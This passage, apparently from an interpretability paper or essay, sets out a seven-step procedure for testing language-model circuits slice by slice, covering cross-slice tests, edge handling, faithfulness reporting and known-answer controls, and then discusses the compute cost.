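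### A procedure for testing circuits slice by slice

These results suggest a procedure for a researcher who wants to make a claim about a whole task.

1. **Define the slices before looking for circuits.** They should cover changes that might require a different computation, such as the position of the answer.

2. **Find at least two circuits for each slice, using separate prompts.** The difference between their scores on the same test set measures the noise in the search itself, which the noise floor of Rai and colleagues leaves out. If two circuits from the same slice differ by ten points, a shortfall of 12 points for a circuit from another slice is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

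3. **Test every circuit on every slice.** The researcher should also test the circuit found on all the prompts together. If that circuit passes everywhere but the separate circuits repeatedly fail on each other's slices, it may contain several mechanisms.

4. **Keep only the chosen edges when testing.** Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this more generous test raised the accuracy of the universal edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A circuit could pass on every slice because of edges that are not part of the explanation.

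5. **Report the raw gap next to each faithfulness ratio.** If the full model's effect in a slice is small compared with its sampling error, the researcher should not use the ratio to accept or reject the circuit. A high percentile of the divergence can show how bad the failures within a slice are.

6. **Run the search on cases with a known answer.** A network with random weights shows how easily the method produces a false explanation. A model trained to use two different mechanisms shows whether the method can tell them apart.

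7. **State which slices the claim covers.** From the results for Qwen, a researcher could say that the eighth-object circuit scored at least 0.86 at all eight positions tested. That would not justify saying that the model finds the object in the same way at every position, or that the circuit would work on a list of 20 objects.

The main objection is the amount of computation required. With eight slices and three circuits for each, the researcher has to run 24 searches and 192 tests. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours for their circuit searches, on models that are tiny by current standards. A researcher without that much computing time could test one circuit on every slice, which takes one search and eight tests. That would be enough to find a failure like the one on the eighth object, but not to tell whether the model uses more than one mechanism.
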